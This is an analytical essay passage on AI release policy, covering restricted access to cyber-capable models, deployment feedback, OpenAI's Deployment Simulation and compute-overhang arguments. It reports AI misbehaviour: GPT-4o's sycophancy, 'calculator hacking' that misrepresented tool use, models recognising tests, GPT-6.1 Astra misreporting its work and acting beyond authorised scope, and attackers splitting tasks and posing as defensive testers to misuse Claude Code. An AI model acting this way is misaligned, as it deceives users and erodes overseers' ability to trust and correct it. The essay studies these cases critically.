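Over those five months, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100, so a was greater than r and the backlog tripled. In May, Anthropic had said that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about six in ten of those reports would still have had no known patch by November. Some of the backlog is certainly not real, because many unchecked reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers make without announcing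 them.

Flaws had become easy to find but were still slow to check and repair. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies patched their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of a security product based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference in speed largely to the companies fixing their own software and not having to wait for volunteers.

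A harsher assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixes. Garrity counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 covers every patch the company knows of. The two counts already differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard and suspected careless record-keeping. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the software's own maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

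Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar experience. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports through Glasswing and had looked into 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl may be an unusually hard case, since other AI tools had already checked it. Still, every false report takes up volunteer time that could have gone into a patch.

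The low number of patches doesn't show that public release would have worked better. Public release would have given more attackers access to the model and sent more reports to the same volunteers. Models can write patches too, but these can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to review them. Restricted access does hurt a developer's credibility, because outsiders who can't inspect the evidence will find it hard to tell a safety measure from a sales campaign. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the findings but thought something was "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

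Anthropic did not wait for the patches either. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), it announced a public version of its Mythos-class models, called Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing launched. VulnCheck noted that day that the public ledger still listed just 27 fixes. Anthropic had always tied wider release to better safeguards against misuse, and only a week earlier it had written that, as far as it knew, no developer had built strong enough ones. It had set no target for how much software should be repaired first. Even the most careful release of 2026 therefore did not include the wait that Alexander's standard requires.

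### How long the buffer lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had taken less than one month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found GPT-5.5 about as skilled at cyberattacks as Mythos. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

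The two models were less closely matched than they looked. According to Epoch AI, some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the two. The version Anthropic's partners received was much better at writing exploits. Even so, sceptics could fairly say that OpenAI had put a strong hacking model on public sale and no catastrophe had followed. This is evidence for release, but it covers only a few months and a somewhat weaker model.

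Models with downloadable weights do more to end a buffer, because nobody can recall them. On 13 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted flaw-finding tests. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from such progress that the argument over restricting Mythos no longer mattered.

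That was premature. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of tasks and placed it level with Anthropic models from November 2025 and February 2026, well behind Mythos. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The gap is short and shrinking, but a five-month delay is still useful if people use it to prepare.

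By August, the gap had narrowed again. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had outscored both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's newest models, on one test of finding known flaws. Epoch AI had already judged that test close to its ceiling, so the harder test of writing exploits is more informative. On that test, GLM-5.3 came just behind the two American models. Z.ai, which develops open models, also adopted a buffer by giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and holding back the weights for two weeks. However, two weeks is only about as long as it takes to produce a patch for one serious flaw, and users then need more time to install it.

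### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

The US government also tried to control who had these models, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5, the Trump administration barred anyone who was not a US national from using Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day.

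In the same weeks, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that officials would approve access "customer by customer", and called this the government's first request that an American AI company restrict a launch in advance.

These delays were hardly adaptation buffers in Toner's sense. A buffer is useful because defenders work during it, and the June directive shut out foreign defenders, including those in allied countries. The European Union had been offered access to Mythos earlier that month but lost it within days. Europeans and Americans use the same operating systems, so a flaw that a European team fails to find leaves Americans exposed too. The episode does count against the premise that only public exposure works, because the capabilities of a withheld model alarmed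 officials enough that they reacted within weeks, though not very steadily.

### Where public release helps, and where restricted access does

Public release helps society adapt most when millions of people have to change what they do and a mistake does them little harm. People learn to distrust fluent fake emails by seeing a lot of them. Teachers could not have redesigned their homework around a chatbot they weren't allowed to try, and legislators tend to act on things their voters have encountered. A fraud or a failed exam is bad for the person involved, but society recovers and learns from it. Even in these cases, people can learn most of the habits they need from a model that is six months old, which weakens the case for releasing each model as soon as it is ready.

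Restricted access works better when a few specialists can build the defence and attackers would benefit immediately. Software patching fits this description at first. An attacker with a new model needs one exploitable flaw, whereas defenders have to find it, confirm it, write a patch and get everyone to install it. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) describes a critical flaw in a file-sharing program that Mythos had discovered and attackers were exploiting by October. Such cases have been rare so far, and VulnCheck knew of two among 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But that figure covers flaws that defenders found and made public, so it can't show what attackers would have done with the model itself.

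A list of approved users becomes more of a problem the longer access stays restricted. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, and a company that chooses among them will leave out people with good reasons to be included. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on American frontier models hindered its work, so it used the freely downloadable GLM-5.2 instead. This is a concrete example of the dispersed-knowledge argument for public release, and it is why access should widen in stages during the buffer period.

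Since October, Anthropic has tried to do this by restricting particular abilities instead of whole models. The public can use Claude Opus 5.5, while verified security teams can apply for one of three tiers with fewer safeguards. In a test of 50 cyberattack tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user and 46 for users in the tier for defensive work. In the tier for authorised attack testing they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. If the safeguards work, this arrangement gives the public time to get used to a model without giving everyone access to its most dangerous abilities. Doubts about the safeguards led Anthropic to pause general releases that November.

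The case for restricted access is strongest in biology. Laboratories, manufacturers and health agencies would build the broad medical countermeasures that Altman has called for, and they could do so with a model that nobody else can use. The public would learn nothing useful from access to a model that helps to design a virus. A single user could also start an epidemic that killed people before they had a chance to adapt.

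## The argument that safety requires feedback from real use

Society is not the only party that has to learn from a new model. The company that built it has to find out how it fails, and OpenAI argues that no company can do this entirely in the laboratory. If that is right, a company that withholds a model until it is safe may never learn how to make it safe. The argument has four premises:

- Some important failures appear only when people really use the model.
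- The company notices them.
- It corrects them before they do serious harm.
- What it learns still holds for stronger models.

How well these hold depends on the kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | How it comes to light | What full public release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible to users | People complain | Speed, and a wider range of users |
| Rare, or hidden from the user | Someone searches a very large number of conversations | A sample big enough to contain it |
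| Deliberate misuse | Monitoring, or reports from victims | Real criminals, and real victims |
| Slow effects on people and society | Studies that follow people for months or years | Time and numbers, but no comparison group |
| Behaviour that appears only when the stakes are high or the model sees no sign of a test | Possibly only the harm itself | Very little until the occasion arises |

The rarer a failure is, the more conversations it takes to find. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 3/p conversations. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, that is about 3,000, which any company can collect before a launch. For one that occurs once in ten million, it is about 30 million, which only a popular product generates, and somebody still has to recognise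 the failure.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

The best-documented failure of the frequent, visible kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

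The trouble came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and trains it to give more answers that score well. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the model's memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

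Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests of skills and personality, safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results were generally good and the trial users seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

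The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flattering model for up to five days. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' doubts, which it disclosed in a second explanation on 2 May.

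This is good evidence that the public can notice in a weekend what a company's tests have missed, but weaker evidence that the company needed the public, because its own testers had already noticed something. The trial with a small number of users was also real use, and its results were misleading. The feedback from the thumbs-up button was probably misleading too. A person who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant is in a poor position to report a fault, and a company that trains on that person's approval will get more flattery. The full release added people who compared their experiences and complained in public, and OpenAI thanked them for doing so.

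OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion from the episode than its general case for iterative deployment. It relies on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it already knows about, and wants real-world use to help with "more subtle or emerging issues", such as changes in tone. It also promised to let problems of deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating invented facts) more to track progress than to stop a release.

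### Failures that users don't report

User complaints don't reveal failures that users can't see. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A user who gets the right answer has no reason to complain, even though the model has misrepresented what it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800, for a later model, GPT-5.4. Release put these cases into OpenAI's logs, but the company still had to search the logs to find them.

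Misuse gives the feedback argument better support, because a company's own testers can only guess what a determined attacker will try. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign it had detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The attackers broke the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic would have had trouble inventing this attack itself. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, warned the organisations affected and improved its detection methods. However, the attackers had already broken into a small number of their targets, so the response came too late to prevent those break-ins. Such a report also doesn't show how much misuse went undetected.

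Slow effects are even harder to measure. OpenAI says one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. It could have learned this only from a released product. But usage logs don't show whether confiding in a chatbot does people good, because they don't include a similar group of people who went without it. A trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025 was better suited to that question. It followed nearly 1,000 volunteers for four weeks, and those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence. The cause was still unclear, since people chose how much to use it. Four weeks is also a short time to study a social effect, although it is a long time for a chatbot to stay unchanged. OpenAI had made five major updates to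 GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

The hardest failures to find in a laboratory are those that a model shows only when it has a chance to do something serious, or when nothing suggests that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. In one set of tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of a goal), 62% of cases included written reasoning about how the model was being overseen, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

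That is a strong reason to want evidence from realistic conditions, but not to expect it from public release, because ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do anything catastrophic. A model could answer homework questions honestly for a year without anyone learning how it would behave with control of a bank's computers. If it did misbehave there, the first failure anyone observed might already be a disaster. The premise that the company corrects failures before they do serious harm is therefore least plausible for the most harmful failures.

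Noticing failures also takes more computing power than it used to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had accepted a 20% overhead in computing power for new safety monitoring. Much monitoring depends on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged its new model of that name was harder to monitor in this way. A company can therefore have more evidence from real use than ever but be less able to interpret it.

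### Replaying old conversations through a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that obtains some of the feedback without releasing the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it for general readers, and the paper by Williams and colleagues gives the details. Deployment Simulation, as OpenAI calls it, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
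2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, which no user receives.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model count the known kinds, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, make the same counts in real conversations and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tools, and compared the forecasts with two baselines. One was Challenging Prompts, a set of tests OpenAI already used, made from real prompts that had provoked bad behaviour. The other was the assumption that the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would stay where it was with the previous model.

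| What the team compared | Deployment Simulation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of change, in 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 | Challenging Prompts: 7 |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rate, for 9 kinds of disallowed content | 6 | Challenging Prompts: 3 |
| Closer estimate, for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour | 11 | No change: 9 |
| Closer estimate, for the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 8 | No change: 3 |

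The widely quoted figure of 92% comes from the top row. Twelve out of 13 is an impressive score, but the sample is small. Even if the cases were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. Across all the categories the team tracked, the figure was 84%.

The third row is less favorable to OpenAI's method. OpenAI had preregistered the prediction that the method would beat the assumption of no change, but on the registered measure it did not. The advantage over Challenging Prompts is also less certain than it looks, because the team improved its simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the outcomes, and corrected some errors after looking. Williams and colleagues say that the final result of that comparison should not count as confirmatory.

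A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where the team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' questions were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as the way the web browser worked. Flaws in the simulation caused most of the large errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old questions were therefore a fairly good substitute for new ones, at least between models as closely related as these.

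The method still can't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method also evaluates only one reply at a time, and it can't predict what people will ask of a model that can do something new.

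Agents, which act on computers instead of just answering, pose a further problem, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the computer's responses. In a trial on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, included forecasts made this way from internal coding sessions.

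### Does the method replace release?

Deployment Simulation needs conversations that people have already had, so a company that had never released anything could not use it in this form. But the model being tested does not have to be released, and conversations with one released model can be used to test many later ones.

Older conversations can also work. The team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would behave better, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest result, but the questions were written for far weaker models, and outsiders can use the same data to check a company's claims.

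Some important failures therefore appear only in realistic conversations, but these need not come from real use of the new model, because past releases have already supplied a great many. The feedback argument is still a good reason to release some models to the public and to keep checking forecasts against what happens, but it is a much weaker reason to release the newest model as soon as it is finished.

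The same data bear on the premise that lessons carry over to stronger models. Assuming no change worked well because nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in its predecessor. But the rates of the other 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5, even though the two models are closely related. In the coding simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A company's knowledge of where to look for problems seems to stay useful for longer than its confidence about what it will find. These results support OpenAI's own caution about applying old lessons to new models.

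### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a chance to act on such evidence in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release.

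*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the Journal's report that internal tests had shown the new model to be worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly become less lazy.

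Laboratory tests found these important faults, and public release would have been a poor way to discover them. A person who asks an agent to do a job and receives a false account of it may never learn that the account was false. Users would eventually have noticed the model's willingness to act without permission, but only after damage such as deleted files.

The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o episode, that deception could block a launch. If the two are connected, the most lasting lesson of April 2025 was a rule about launches, which applied to a far more capable model 17 months later. A technical finding about GPT-4o would probably not have stayed useful for as long.

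There are limits to what one cancellation can prove, because the public hears about the faults that tests caught but not the ones they missed. Several academics made related points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but warned that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. He added that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared may not fix the cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

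Withholding the model delayed customers only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model, is dated 17 November, at most seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due. OpenAI could also keep learning from the cancelled model. Davis (2026) says in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the Journal's report, that the company planned to investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research.

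### Users as test subjects

If a company releases a model partly to find out how it fails, its users are taking part in an experiment. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, objected to this in The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023). He imagined a drug company announcing that it would address a medicine's known safety problems by releasing it gradually. He argued that nobody would accept this, because a drug company must test its product on volunteers who have given informed consent, and show that it is safe and effective, before selling it to the public. He called gradual iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure" and wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof as drug companies.

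That last charge is too strong, because OpenAI did find a fault in GPT-4o by releasing it, and then corrected the fault. But Mizrahi is right that releasing a product doesn't fix anything by itself, and the charge about consent doesn't depend on whether the experiment works.

People choose to use ChatGPT, but they can't consent to a change that nobody has told them about. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle. The company has since promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

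A better answer is a monitored rollout that starts with people who have agreed to try an unfinished model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase to some launches, whose testers would be closer to Mizrahi's informed volunteers. But enthusiasts who sign up for early versions are not typical users, and probably include few of the people whom a flattering chatbot would harm most. Deployment Simulation avoids more of the problem because no user receives the unreleased model's replies. It still poses some privacy risk to the people whose conversations it uses, who have allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

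Defenders of early release can also use the comparison with medicine in their favor. Drug trials are too small to find rare side effects. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, but only about a 26% chance if it strikes one in 10,000. Regulators approve drugs knowing this, and keep monitoring them as millions of people take them. On this view, AI companies also have to learn about some risks after release, as medicine always has, and they are open about doing so.

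The comparison with drugs supports monitoring a model after release, but not skipping the checks before it. The post-approval trials Mizrahi mentions begin only after a regulator, which does not profit from sales, has judged the drug safe enough to sell. Manufacturers then have to report serious side effects, and the regulator can take the drug off the market. By contrast, most of what the public knows about GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty comes from OpenAI, which also made both launch decisions. The independent oversight Barez calls for would address that gap. The full drug approval process would be hard to apply to a product that changes every few months and has thousands of uses, but an outside check on the few most serious risks would not have to cover every use.

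Even with monitored rollouts and better announcements, consent has another limit, because the harm from misuse, unlike a drug's side effects, falls mainly on people other than the user. The organisations that spies attacked with Claude Code in 2025 may never have used Claude, so no agreement between Anthropic and its customers could have given consent on their behalf.

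## The argument that delay now causes a larger jump later

Adaptation and feedback both work best when each model is a small step beyond the last. Delay gives people longer to adjust between steps, but according to the overhang argument, it also makes the next step bigger. While nobody trains a stronger model, the things needed to build one keep piling up, and whoever starts again can use them all at once.

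The unused potential that builds up during a delay is called an overhang. It may be computing power, which accumulates when factories keep making chips while models stop improving, or it may be the capability of models that a company has built but not released. Withheld capability raises separate problems, because the company can already use it. The usual objection to a pause in training concerns computing power.

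Altman raised this objection in OpenAI's February 2023 statement on AGI, in a passage that the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for the "takeoff", the progress from the first AGI to far stronger successors, to be slow. He thought an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". One commenter gave the example of a ten-year delay, after which chips might be so good that an AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop, whereas an AGI built early would need huge and conspicuous computers.

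Another commenter objected that companies in 2023 could still have spent far more on computing than they did, so the overhang was already large. Later events support this objection. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, before ChatGPT factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Much of AI's rapid progress in the following years came from using up that capacity.

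### Three reasons to hurry first and slow down later

Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct the fuller reasoning in Astral Codex Ten that year. He had not asked OpenAI and was guessing from debates he had heard.

His "race argument" is about when a company should use its lead to slow down. Safety researchers learn more from strong models than from weak ones, so an extra year of study is more useful just before models become dangerous. Suppose that a careful company is two years ahead of its careless rivals. It can slow down for two years at any time before they catch up, but only once. Slowing down now would give its researchers two more years to stop chatbots from using offensive language, while waiting would give them two more years to stop an advanced AI from building superweapons. On this argument, the company should keep going at full speed now and slow down later.

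According to the compute argument, the time between an AI somewhat smarter than people and one vastly smarter (Alexander uses IQs of 200 and 1,000 as rough labels) should be as long as possible, because people could study the weaker system and it might help with the research. If researchers find all the easy improvements in algorithms now, further progress will depend on bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they leave those improvements undiscovered, the weaker AI might find them itself and improve rapidly on the computers it already has.

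The fire alarm argument also depends on timing. If a limited disaster frightens governments into acting, it would be better for that to happen five years before the worst systems arrive than five months before, and hurrying now might give them more time.

All three arguments give up time now to gain time later. Alexander says this is a good deal only if the haste really does buy time later, if a little late time is worth a lot of early time, and if everyone involved then plays their part. Suppose that haste costs E years now and buys L years later, that a late year is worth v early ones, and that p is the chance that people keep the extra time and use it well. Then haste pays only if

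p·v·L > E

Alexander noted that forecasters on Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which he thought was something of an overreaction. Suppose the companies' haste took away six of those twelve years and gave them a two-year lead. For the trade to be worthwhile, a late year would have to be worth more than three early ones, even if the lead was certain to last and be used well. If the chance of that was one in three, a late year would have to be worth more than nine early ones.

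He doubted all three conditions. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's advances several other companies had comparable models, so the haste had "just moved everyone forward together". The safety researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing models. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. The plan also required companies to use a lead for safety instead of profitable products, just when those products would be worth most.

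### A one-year pause in numbers

The size of the jump after a pause depends on what happens during the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. A lab that resumes training may catch up with where it would have been, or it may continue at its old rate from where it stopped. The actual outcome would probably fall between these two.

Suppose a company trains a new model every six months, each with twice the computing power of the last, and a one-year pause cancels the models due in months 6 and 12. The invented figures below show units of computing power per model.

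| Month | No pause | Pause, chip purchases continue | Pause, purchases grow half as fast | Pause, purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 12 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

If chip purchases continue during the pause, the first model after it uses eight times as much computing power as the last one before it, rather than the usual two times. If the stock of chips grows half as fast during the pause, the jump is fourfold and every model after the pause comes six months late. If purchases stop, the jump is the usual twofold and every model after the pause comes a full year late.

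Even in the worst case, a pause never puts the company ahead of where it would have been without one. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, argues that people often confuse the claim that a pause does harm overall with the claim that it helps less than one might think. The table by itself supports only the second claim. Supporting the first requires showing that the larger jump does more harm than the extra time prevents. If danger begins at 6 units, for example, it arrives in month 18 with or without the pause, but the pause would leave people with only a 1-unit model to study for those eighteen months, when they could have had six months with a 4-unit model.

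Whoever imposed the pause can also avoid the jump by lifting it gradually, allowing a 2-unit model first and then a 4-unit one. This requires an enforceable limit, because a voluntary pause that collapses when one company breaks it would probably end with the full jump.

A ban on training would probably not stop companies from buying chips, because they would still want more to serve their customers. By mid-2026, according to the Second Thoughts essay, the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months and demand was growing even faster. Even four-year-old chips had become more expensive to rent. Chip designers would also keep working, so the same money would buy more computing power after the ban. One commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* assumed a fourfold improvement with each generation of chips and concluded that a billion dollars would go 64 times as far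 after a three-year pause. The fourfold rate comes from comparing two graphics cards, so the estimate is very rough. Funding would limit how quickly anyone could take advantage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and that investors are unlikely to pay for a huge expansion while the returns are so uncertain.

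### What if most of the progress comes from algorithms?

The table leaves out algorithms, which may matter more than chips. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in California's law. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

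Suppose that in the same example algorithms also double in efficiency every six months. The normal step from one model to the next is then fourfold. If chip purchases stop during the pause but research continues, the first new model has twice the computing power and algorithms eight times as efficient, for a 16-fold jump. The jump is the same size if research stops but purchases continue. If neither stops, it is 64-fold. Only a pause that covers both keeps the step at its normal size. A ban on large training runs would slow research somewhat, since researchers need experiments, but much of the improvement in algorithms would still accumulate.

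Some proposals therefore limit research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power, then shift some of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too short by itself. The chips would stay in use, but companies could switch them back to research, so a cap like this would also have to be lifted gradually.

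Kaplan's statement fits poorly with the compute argument as Alexander reconstructed it. Intense research was supposed to use up the easy improvements and leave computing power as the main limit on progress, but after almost four more years of it, algorithms were still supplying most of the gains. A defender could say that each improvement people find is one fewer for a smarter AI to find suddenly, but this is reassuring only if few are left. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that many are left, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb. An AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might find algorithms that let thousands of copies run on the same machines,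 so hurrying doesn't guarantee gradual progress either.

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for cases where a technology jumped ahead after a halt and found none. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI might be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. If algorithms now provide most of the progress, AI looks more like other technologies than the reader assumed, and a pause that stopped algorithmic research would leave less to catch up on.

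Progress from algorithms is hard to separate from progress from computing power, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Pachocki likewise wrote in September that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power, which he saw as the main driver over several years. Some of the progress Kaplan credits to algorithms may therefore have depended on more chips.

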